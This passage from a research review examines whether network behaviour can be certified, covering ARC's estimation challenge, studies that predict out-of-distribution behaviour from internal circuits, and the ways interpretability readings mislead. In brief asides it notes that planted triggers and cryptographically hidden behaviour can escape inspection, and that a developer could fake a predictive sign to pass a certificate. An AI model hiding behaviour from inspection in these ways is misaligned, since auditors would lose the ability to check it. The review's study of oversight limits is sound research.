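The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the platform AIcrowd have since opened the problem to outsiders through a contest, described in ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed budget of operations, and they may use sampling. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers chose wider and shallower networks,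 with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to make cumulant methods more competitive.

The forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* compares an analytic estimate with plain sampling across network widths and depths. The table gives the analytic estimate's squared error divided by that of sampling with the same amount of compute, so values below 1 favour the analytic estimate. The measurements come from one contestant, are unreviewed, and use the median network in each group.

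| Layers | 64 units wide | 256 units wide | 1,024 units wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At the size used in Phase 1, the two methods perform about equally. This is consistent with the organisers' report, because contestants could use more efficient sampling than the plain kind compared here.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey that another contestant compiled with the help of a language model, collects possible reasons for the decline. One is that each layer adds a small error to the estimated means, and later layers in these networks neither shrink nor enlarge such errors, so they accumulate. Another is that tracking more cumulants helps less as depth increases. When one contestant tested the organisers' third-order method, its advantage over sampling fell from a factor of 46 at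 four layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method also became unstable.

The survey also describes a way to combine the two approaches. A contestant calculated the average activations in the sixth layer analytically, then sampled. If the sampled activations in that layer were above the calculated average, the contestant corrected the final result accordingly. This cut the error by a factor of 2.4 on networks not used to develop the method. Any error in the calculated average carries over into the result, so the combination doesn't fully keep sampling's guarantee.

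### From random weights to trained ones

Cumulant propagation was designed for networks with random weights, whereas certificates concern trained networks. It assumes that the distribution of activations is close to a bell curve and that the lowest-order departures from that shape matter most. This is reasonable when each unit adds up many unrelated random terms. Training gives the weights structure, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that particular higher-order departures can then become much more important. The paper compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update the estimator with each step of training by identifying which departures it now has to track.

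In a first attempt at training with such estimates, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using the estimated loss instead of losses on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the weights become less random. Earlier work by Fischer and others had used means and covariances to train small networks on handwritten digits, so such estimates can be useful beyond random weights. Neither result bounds the error of an estimate for a given trained network.

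If ARC succeeds, its estimates would be most valuable for behaviour that never appears in training. Ordinary training cannot correct a dangerous response that one input in a billion triggers if it never includes such an input. Researchers could still estimate the response's probability from the weights, then train the network to reduce it. This would also help if such inputs later became more common.

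The calculation still needs formulas for the distribution of inputs and for the loss. Wu and colleagues suggest that board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments could supply both. For photographs or ordinary text, people have only examples, and they list that case as an open problem. Compact proofs have a similar limit, since the guarantee of 95.3% applies to sequences drawn uniformly from a known list. Both methods can replace the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones, but only where somebody has already defined the inputs and the correct answers.

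## Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input from internal mechanisms

When nobody can define the inputs exactly enough for a proof or an estimate, a less ambitious approach is to study a network's internals while it handles familiar inputs, predict how it will behave on another kind of input, and check the prediction. This is useful only if the prediction is more accurate than simpler ones based on the network's test scores, its confidence in its answers or its training settings.

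### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training examples. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Both rules accept `(()())` and reject `())((`. The counting rule accepts `())(` because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket has nothing to close.

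Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so a network can reach perfect accuracy with either rule. All 270 networks correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of these two kinds. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule. A network that counts should accept all of these, and one that checks nesting should reject them all.

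The networks had one to three layers, with two or four attention heads in each. The researchers also varied weight decay, a training technique that shrinks weights that don't help with the task, and trained each combination 15 times with different random seeds. On the new strings, 66 networks rejected nothing and 28 rejected at least 90%, including three that rejected everything. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples could shift the share rejected by more than 90 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that networks cluster around distinct rules. But only 53% of the networks rejected less than 20% or more than 80% of the strings, so many seem to have followed neither rule consistently.

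To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at how its heads distribute attention from the final position, where the network produces its output. A position violates the nesting rule if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to and including that position, as happens only at the third position of the familiar string `())((`. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violating position more attention than any other position, or gives every violating position less. They flagged a network if at least one head did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

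None of the one-layer networks had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those flagged rejected more than half of the new strings. The flag missed about a third of the networks that rejected that many, perhaps because a network can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention.

Li and colleagues compared this flag with a predictor that used only depth, number of heads and weight decay. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing gives 0.5. On networks held out at random, the flag scored 0.85, a predictor trained on general attention statistics scored 0.88, and the predictor using only those three settings scored 0.95. Part of each score comes from the one-layer networks, which are easy to get right.

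The ranking changed when the researchers held out all 30 networks with a particular depth and weight decay. The flag then scored 0.73 and the attention statistics 0.75. The training settings scored 0.54 and could hardly have done better, because they were almost the same for all 30 networks. This comparison is harder and more useful because the networks came from one recipe and the usual test cannot tell them apart.

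A simple behavioural test would still beat all these predictors. Anyone who knows the two rules can run the network on a few strings like `())(` and see what it does. The flag depends on the same knowledge, because Li and colleagues defined it using the nesting rule. The attention statistics do not refer to that rule, but using them requires training a predictor on other networks whose behaviour on the new strings is already known. The experiment therefore shows that a network's internal activity on familiar inputs can help predict its behaviour on new ones, but it does not yet give an auditor a reason to prefer this method to a direct test.

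### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict. They forced every head in a network to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which erases any tracking of violations. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The effect on the new strings was often large, and its direction depended on the type of head.

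A violation-detecting head always favours violating positions, where brackets break the nesting rule. A sign-matching head favours them only if the string ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise favours the remaining positions. All the new strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head turns attention away from the violating positions. Flattening the attention made networks with violation-detecting heads reject fewer of the new strings and networks with sign-matching heads reject more. Both types of head are associated with the nesting rule, but the sign-matching type interferes with it. Li and colleagues found the same pattern, with weaker effects, when they ablated one head at a time.

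This result depends on classifying heads by what they do on the new strings. An auditor who has only familiar strings must classify heads by what they do on those instead. Under that classification, flattening the attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. One reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violating positions on the new ones.

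Across networks, the effect of ablation on familiar strings correlated only weakly with its effect on new ones (0.24), so a small effect on familiar strings was weak evidence that the attention patterns did not matter on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

A heuristic left over from early training may cause a similar problem. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 accepted a new string if its first bracket was an opening one, which neither rule predicts. On familiar strings, this heuristic would score 75%, because it accepts everything it should but also half of what it should reject. The 18 networks scored at least 99% on those strings, so they must have relied on something else to classify them.

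Other one-layer networks seemed to pass through the same phase during training before they settled on counting, and none of the 60 trained with weight decay ended up with the heuristic. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the 18 networks kept an early circuit and learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. The behaviour itself is clear, but no accuracy test on familiar strings would have revealed it.

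### The same approach with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models of about 19 million parameters that turn statements into questions. A model can choose which word to move to the front by taking the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules pick "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", and they agree on every training sentence. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the first-auxiliary rule moves "doesn't" instead.

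This time the researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that, just before the model writes the question, gives the main auxiliary more than 20% of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Of those 59, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on the new sentences, and 85% of all the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the rule, so predicting that every model would follow it would be right 67% of the time. Predicting that only the models with such a head would follow it would be right about 72% of the time.

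The sign may be weak because Li and colleagues had to identify it using familiar sentences. In all of these, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that attends to it could help implement either rule. The same ambiguity arises with the neuron that might detect doctors or men, and adding more sentences of the familiar kind would not resolve it.

The head scored 0.76 on the ranking score used for the brackets. Training settings could not have helped with this prediction, because the 79 models differ essentially only in random seed. Ablating the heads changed behaviour on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and every model kept its perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. The heads therefore neither supported nor interfered with the main-clause rule. Li and colleagues accept that the interference they found with brackets shows only that such cases exist.

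### Arithmetic in digits and in words

These models are tiny, and Li and colleagues trained them for their study. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) examined a related question about individual answers, using 13 public language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits, and the same problems in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87.4% of the problems in digits but far fewer in words.

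De Varda and colleagues find the units a model uses by pairing each problem with a version that has the opposite signs, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They record the model's answer to each, right or wrong. They estimate how much each unit contributes to making the first answer more likely than the second, by approximating the effect of replacing its activation with the one from the other problem. The 1% of units with the highest average contribution on problems in digits form the numeric circuit. The researchers find a circuit for each language in the same way and measure its overlap with the numeric one as the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either circuit.

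| | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Average overlap with the numeric circuit | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| Correlation between overlap and accuracy across the 13 models | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Variation in correctness explained by use of the numeric circuit (one model) | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Variation in correctness explained by answer entropy (same model) | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

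An overlap of 0.145 means that the two circuits have about a quarter of their units in common, compared with about 1% for random sets of that size. Languages with more overlap also had higher accuracy. Across models, the correlation of 0.75 in English is strong but imprecise, because with only 13 models the 95% confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.92. The Italian correlation is not statistically significant. Better training might also increase both overlap and accuracy without one explaining the other.

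Comparisons between problems within one model avoid that difficulty. For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the contributions of the units in the numeric circuit. Models answered correctly more often on problems that drew more on this circuit. The correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with medians between 0.29 and 0.38.

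Failure was easier to predict than success. When a problem barely engaged the numeric circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. Strong engagement made a correct answer more likely, but the model could still fail for other reasons. Part of this asymmetry comes from low accuracy on problems written in words. The median model got about 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so predicting failure on all of them would usually be right. The circuit's engagement could still be used to flag a particular answer as probably wrong, but not to certify that it is correct.

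De Varda and colleagues compared the circuit measure with predictors that did not use the circuit, all on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The best of these was answer entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy was slightly better than the circuit measure in English, nearly four times as good in Spanish and nearly twice as good in Italian. The circuit measure did at least as well as two probes, which are classifiers trained to predict correctness from the model's activations. Adding it to entropy and the probes improved the prediction in all three languages, so it provided information that they did not.

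The circuit measure also has practical limits. It requires running the model on the problem whose answer is in doubt, whereas Li and colleagues made their predictions from familiar strings alone. Number words are harder for these models than digits, but probably not new to them. The reference circuit must also come from problems the model can solve, since circuits found on digit problems that the models got wrong did not predict success on problems with number words. An auditor therefore needs behavioural evidence before the circuit is informative.

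The closest earlier work that de Varda and colleagues cite is by Sun (2025), who predicted a model's overall performance from circuit stability, roughly how consistently it uses the same circuit across inputs. De Varda and colleagues add predictions for single problems. They say they have no theory of why overlap correlates with accuracy, and that they have not worked out what the units in their circuits compute.

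### Circuits for the same class in different styles

Image classifiers provide the highest reported scores. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, propose a Circuit Alignment Score for how consistently a classifier recognises each class across different kinds of picture. One of their datasets, PACS, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, including dogs and guitars. A network trains on three of these styles, called domains, and the researchers test it on the fourth. They compute the score from the three training domains:

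1. For one class in one domain, run the network on images of that class. Set one unit at a time to zero, record how much the score for the correct class changes, and keep the units with the largest effects.
2. Set each of these units to zero again and record how the selected units in the next layer respond. The units and the connections between them form the circuit for that class in that domain.
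3. Compare the circuits from two domains with a measure of similarity between graphs that runs from 0 to 1. Let *S*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between the circuit for class *i* in the first domain and the circuit for class *j* in the second.
4. Subtract the average similarity between different classes from the average similarity within classes. With *c* classes,

score = (1/*c*) Σ *S*ᵢᵢ − (1/(*c*(*c* − 1))) Σ over *i* ≠ *j* of *S*ᵢⱼ

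Suppose there are only two classes, dogs and horses. The dog circuits for photographs and cartoons have a similarity of 0.8, the horse circuits 0.7, and the two pairs that mix a dog circuit with a horse circuit 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the average same-class similarity minus the average mixed-pair similarity, or 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It falls if the dog circuit changes between domains or if the dog and horse circuits become alike.

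Banerjee and colleagues computed the score for 48 classifiers, which combine four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. They measured how well the score ranked the classifiers by accuracy on the missing domain, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking. The other two datasets have 65 and 345 classes.

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
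| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between models on unlabelled images from the new domain | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Similarity of activations between domains (CKA) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The score beats the best behavioural predictor in the table on all three datasets, which neither of the other studies achieved. Another circuit-based measure reached 0.98 on PACS, but it requires calibration data that cover the new conditions. Extracting the circuits again with different images from the same domain changed them much less than switching domains did (average dissimilarity of 0.10 against 0.50 on PACS), so the score is not mainly measuring noise.

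Some of the figures deserve caution. The six correlations that Banerjee and colleagues list for DomainNet's separate domains average 0.76, not 0.79. The number of units kept per layer also matters. The results in the table use 30, 60 and 164 units for the three datasets, the numbers that gave the highest correlation with accuracy on the missing domain. Calculating that correlation requires labelled images from the missing domain. The advantage does not depend only on this choice, because with 30 units on Office-Home the correlation is still 0.78.

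The 48 classifiers all had different set-ups, with one run each, so the experiment cannot show whether the score separates networks that differ only in their random seed. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way tended to have low scores and low accuracy, while those trained with invariant risk minimisation, a method that discourages reliance on features whose meaning varies between domains, had high scores and high accuracy. Architecture and training method alone might therefore predict accuracy well, as training settings did for the brackets, but the published comparison does not include such a predictor.

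### What the alignment score needs and assumes

Banerjee and colleagues' score uses no data from the new domain. They present it as a prediction from the weights alone, but finding the circuits requires labelled images from the training domains, because they select units by their effect on images of each class. They also insert small modules into a frozen network and train the modules on the training domains. In three of the four architectures, the circuits consist entirely of units from these modules. They acknowledge that this takes more work than a measure computed purely from weights, and add that the same score could be used with other ways of extracting circuits.

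The images must also come from more than one domain, because with a single domain there is nothing to compare. In that case, the correlation with accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. A hospital that had trained a classifier on X-rays from one machine could not use the method to predict the classifier's accuracy on images from another machine.

The paper offers a guarantee that the score will rank classifiers correctly. Its proved part concerns sampling. Suppose one classifier's score, averaged over all possible domains, exceeds another's by *m*, and the difference between their scores varies from domain to domain with standard deviation σ. If *M* domains are independent random draws, then

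P(the sample puts the two classifiers in the wrong order) ≤ σ² / (*M m*²)

With three domains, the limit is 33% if σ equals *m*, and it becomes vacuous once σ is more than about 1.7 times *m*. The limit approaches zero as the number of domains grows. But the correct order in this theorem is the order of the average scores, not of accuracy.

Banerjee and colleagues link scores to accuracy by assuming that whenever one classifier is more accurate across domains than another, its average score is also higher. This assumption contains most of what the guarantee was supposed to establish. They acknowledge that they do not prove the assumption, and they offer the correlations in their experiments as support. They also describe the relationship as approximate, with most exceptions among classifiers of similar accuracy, but the ranking theorem requires it to hold for every pair.

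Their theoretical argument for the assumption covers only classifiers with perfect accuracy in every domain. It also requires that, for each class, any two domains share some possible images, which is doubtful for photographs and sketches. Even then, it shows only that accurate classifiers have stable circuits, whereas a certificate must show that classifiers with stable circuits are accurate. Suppose the dogs in the photographs, paintings and cartoons all stand on grass, and no other class does. A classifier that detects grass could use the same distinct "dog" circuit in all three domains and get a high score, then fail on sketches with no background.

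### Whether a predictive sign must be a cause

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an interpretation partly by how well it predicts behaviour on unseen inputs, and that it can predict well without identifying a cause. Other sciences routinely use predictors that are not causes. For example, geneticists have linked red hair to a person's tolerance of painkillers, and the link can be informative even though dyeing the hair would not change that tolerance.

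*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets a stricter standard for explaining what a network computes. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if changes to parts of the network have the same effects as the matching changes to the algorithm. For example, an algorithm might take four binary inputs, check whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and report whether the two answers agree. Given 0, 0, 1, 0, it reports disagreement, because the first pair is equal and the second is not. Suppose a researcher finds the units in the network that carry the answer for the first pair and replaces their activations with those from 0, 1, 1, 0, where the first pair is unequal. The network should now report agreement, because the answer for both pairs is "unequal". The algorithm explains the network only if swaps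 like this keep giving the predicted result.

Like sharpness, a predictive sign can help forecast how networks from one training recipe will behave, but a developer who wants a certificate may be able to fake it. Ablating the heads in the question-forming models barely changed their behaviour, so a developer could remove this sign, and perhaps plant it in another model, without changing which rule the model follows. A component that produces the behaviour is harder to fake in this way, because altering it changes the outputs.

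Testers can also use knowledge of causes to choose which inputs to try. Li and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and others (2026), who inspected the attention patterns of a model doing a counting task, worked out a specific way it could fail, and built a kind of visual illusion to trigger that failure. An auditor could use such an input as a test without trusting the interpretation behind it.

There is some evidence that causal features are better predictors. According to Li and colleagues, Huang and others found in *Internal causal mechanisms robustly predict language model out-of-distribution behaviors* (2025) that features with a causal role on familiar data predicted errors in simulated new conditions better than features without one. This is compatible with the bracket results, since causal features can be better predictors on the whole even if some non-causal ones also work.

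But a causal finding from familiar inputs carries over to new ones only if the component keeps the same role, and in the bracket networks this was not always so. Some heads changed which positions they attended to most, and attention that hardly mattered on familiar strings often mattered a great deal on new ones.

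## How a reading of the internals can be wrong or incomplete

A description of the bracket networks' attention heads that was accurate on familiar strings would have been wrong about some of the heads on new strings. A description can also mislead because another fits the network equally well, or because it is true but leaves out a part of the network that changes the answer.

### Many explanations for one small network

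Exclusive or is a function of two binary inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A program can compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and return 1 if either holds. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on this function and asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of how the network works. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could try every possible circuit.

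They found 85 circuits that compute the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They tried to read each circuit's units as logic gates, and accepted a reading only if the activations matched the gates' outputs. Each circuit had about 536 acceptable readings on average. They also started from two algorithms and looked for groups of units that could carry each algorithm's intermediate results. A match had to pass the swapping test that Geiger and colleagues describe, in which the output must change as the algorithm predicts after every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

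The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. With two units in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 circuit readings, and with five units it had 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

All these explanations agree on the four binary inputs, so they do not cast doubt on the exact claim for those inputs, which anyone can check by trying all four. The ambiguity matters when somebody uses an explanation to predict something else. The 85 circuits may give different outputs when an input is 0.5 or 3, and their perfect scores are no reason to prefer one of them. Méloux and colleagues point out that physics also has rival accounts that make the same predictions from different starting points, such as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations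 of mechanics. An auditor can accept such rivals if they agree throughout the certificate's domain.

Some philosophers of interpretability think there is a single right explanation of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify it with the network's computation over its learned representations. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, which is stricter than matching outputs. But this faithfulness is relative to a stated distribution of inputs, so two explanations could both be faithful on that distribution and disagree outside it.

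### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related ambiguity in Pythia, a family of public language models. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers grouped words into four bands by their frequency in the training text, and drew prompts from each band and from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits in each of five models, 75 in total. Their method removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a spoiled prompt barely changes the output.

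In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for the same word-frequency band typically shared only about 39% of the connections that appeared in either. Circuits for different bands shared about 37%. Someone who compared only circuits for different bands might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues tested this by taking the connections that appeared for only one band and adding them to the connections common to all five conditions. Specialised connections should have helped mainly with their own band, but these raised accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own, depending on the model. The same pipeline detected a real difference in six small transformers trained to follow two different rules. It could still have missed specialisation at particular word positions or in features inside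 a component.

A difference between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, and an auditor who has found one circuit should not assume it is the only route to the answer.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

To apply the swapping test, a researcher must specify where the network stores each intermediate result. Most researchers use a linear map, which rotates the activations and treats a few of the new coordinates as the stored result. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task passes the test perfectly on every network that performs the task. Without some restriction on the map, then, passing the test does not show which algorithm the network uses.

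The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, a complicated map can in effect identify the network's input, compute what the algorithm would return after the swap, and output activations that produce that answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

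In experiments, models had to supply the recipient's name in sentences where one person gives something to another. Pythia models with random weights could not do this, yet they passed the swapping test on 100% of held-out cases when the map was sufficiently complicated. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to 100%.

Restricting the test to linear maps makes it informative, but it also assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store some concepts nonlinearly. Researchers who allow nonlinear maps have no agreed rule for how complicated those maps may be.

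### Explanations that fit the data more than the network

Methods for finding important inputs, features, circuits and algorithms in neural networks have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects these results. They resemble the result of a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed by chance.

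In one demonstration, 300 sentences from film reviews were passed through a version of BERT with random weights, and a probe was trained on the activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing about films. The activations still depended on the words in each sentence, and a word like "dreadful" indicates a negative review. The probe had found a pattern in the reviews that was preserved in the activations.

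Sparse autoencoders can mislead in the same way. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. Researchers often ask a language model to describe what each feature responds to, and score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested such scores on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained models and models with random weights.

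Features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, which suggests more abstract concepts, but stayed tied to one or a few tokens in the random models. A measure of this difference could detect learning that the usual score misses.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a trained public language model, and held parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. The table compares typical scores.

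| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are too close together to certify that a set of features is the one the model uses. They do not show that the features are meaningless, because the partly random versions could still learn. One version let each feature's direction move up to 37 degrees from its starting point, and a space of 2,304 dimensions contains many different directions within that angle.

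### Failure on other inputs

An explanation can capture something real about a network and still fail on new kinds of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on bracket strings and code completion, then simplified their internal representations, as researchers often do to make networks easier to study. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar inputs but less closely on new kinds, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training. In some cases the original network handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version did not, so a researcher relying on the simplified version would have wrongly predicted that the original would fail.

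Published circuits have the same weakness. According to Makou and colleagues, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in 2024 that a well-known circuit for the task with two names fails systematically on some ordinary inputs, even though it performed well on average.

Inspecting one component at a time can also mislead. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a transformer can solve a bracket task even if the attention pattern in one of its layers is nearly random. Ordinary training also produced very different solutions to the task. A network may therefore work perfectly even if one head's pattern looks meaningless, and a sensible pattern may not explain why the network works.

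Interventions on the activations can also create an effect that does not occur in normal use. Suppose unit *u* records whether a sentence is about one person or several, but no later unit uses its value. Unit *v* can change the answer, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. The pair (*u*, *v*) is (1, 0) for one sentence and (−1, 0) for another. A researcher who suspects that the sum *u* + *v* carries the information replaces the second sentence's sum with the first's and leaves the difference *u* − *v* unchanged. The sum is now 1 and the difference is still −1, so *u* is 0 and *v* is 1. The new value of *v* changes the answer, which seems to confirm the researcher's guess, although neither unit affects the answer on ordinary inputs.

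Makelov and others raised this problem of dormant pathways in 2023. Wu and others replied that such an explanation still lets researchers predict and control what the network does under the intervention. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to steer the network, but a certificate concerns what the network does when nobody intervenes.

### What a true explanation leaves out

Someone who read only the line of program B that does the addition could correctly report that the line adds any two whole numbers. To certify the program, they would also have to know that no other line changes the result.

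The same gap exists for a network. Let *E*(*x*) be the lead that the explained part alone would give the correct answer on input *x*, and let *R*(*x*) be the difference that the rest of the network makes. The network answers correctly when

*E*(*x*) + *R*(*x*) > 0

If the explained part, *E*, always gives a lead of at least 5, the certificate requires the contribution from the rest of the network, *R*(*x*), to stay above −5 for every input in the domain. The rest of the network must therefore never overturn the answer. Most findings in mechanistic interpretability describe what a particular component does, so they concern *E*.

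Researchers usually check the rest by ablating it and measuring how much the behaviour changes on a sample of inputs. The average change can be small even if *R*(*x*) = −20 on one input in a million. A planted trigger can have this effect, and the heuristic left over in some bracket networks changed answers only on unfamiliar strings. Ablating components one at a time is an even weaker check, because the remaining components may compensate for the one removed.

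Méloux and colleagues suggest adopting a stricter requirement from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. An auditor could meet this requirement without understanding every component, by proving that the unexplained part of the network never shifts the lead by as much as 5. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs handle unexplained parts this way, but in deeper networks the allowances for error soon exceed the lead.

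### How much current methods cover

The circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from the largest Pythia model contain about 2.8% of its connections. In the four larger models, each circuit preserved at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the kind of words used to find it. The other connections could therefore account for up to a fifth of the accuracy even on words of that kind.

Reported coverage also depends on which connections the test keeps. Many studies select particular connections but then test the circuit with every outgoing connection of the selected components intact. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so an auditor should ask for the stricter test.

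Coverage of a large commercial model is harder to measure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features influence one another in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered individual prompts. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This is encouraging for research into how such models work, but it falls far short of an argument about every prompt in a domain, especially since the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying.

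For sparse autoencoders, nobody knows the full list of features in a real model, so there is no total to measure coverage against. Korznikov and colleagues got around this by inventing the features:

1. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, to serve as the true features.
2. They built artificial activations by adding up about 20 of these features at a time. Some features appeared often and most appeared rarely, as seems to happen in real models.
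3. They trained four types of autoencoder on the activations and gave each type 3,200 features to learn.
4. They compared the learned features with the true ones.

All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The best recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all the features were equally common, the best recovered 99.9%, while another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variation. How well an autoencoder reconstructs activations is therefore a poor guide to how many features it has found.

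Real features may not be independent random directions, so these percentages do not carry over directly to language models. The bias towards common features is still worrying for certification. A feature that is active on one input in a million contributes almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so training does little to make the autoencoder represent it. Random tests are likely to miss the same feature, so they could fail to make up for its absence from the autoencoder.

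Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, a learned system can have hidden behaviour that no efficient method of inspection can detect, so better tools will not remove the problem entirely.

### Stating the claim precisely

One response is to claim only what the evidence supports. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by whether they concern association, intervention or counterfactuals, a distinction drawn by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

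If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may not cause refusals, though, because an earlier layer could influence both its activations and the refusals. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can claim an effect under the tested conditions. But the model may have other mechanisms for refusal, and this one may not work against new ways of tricking the model. A counterfactual claim concerns one occasion, for example that a particular change would have made the model refuse a request it granted. Even if the claim is true, it may not hold for other requests.

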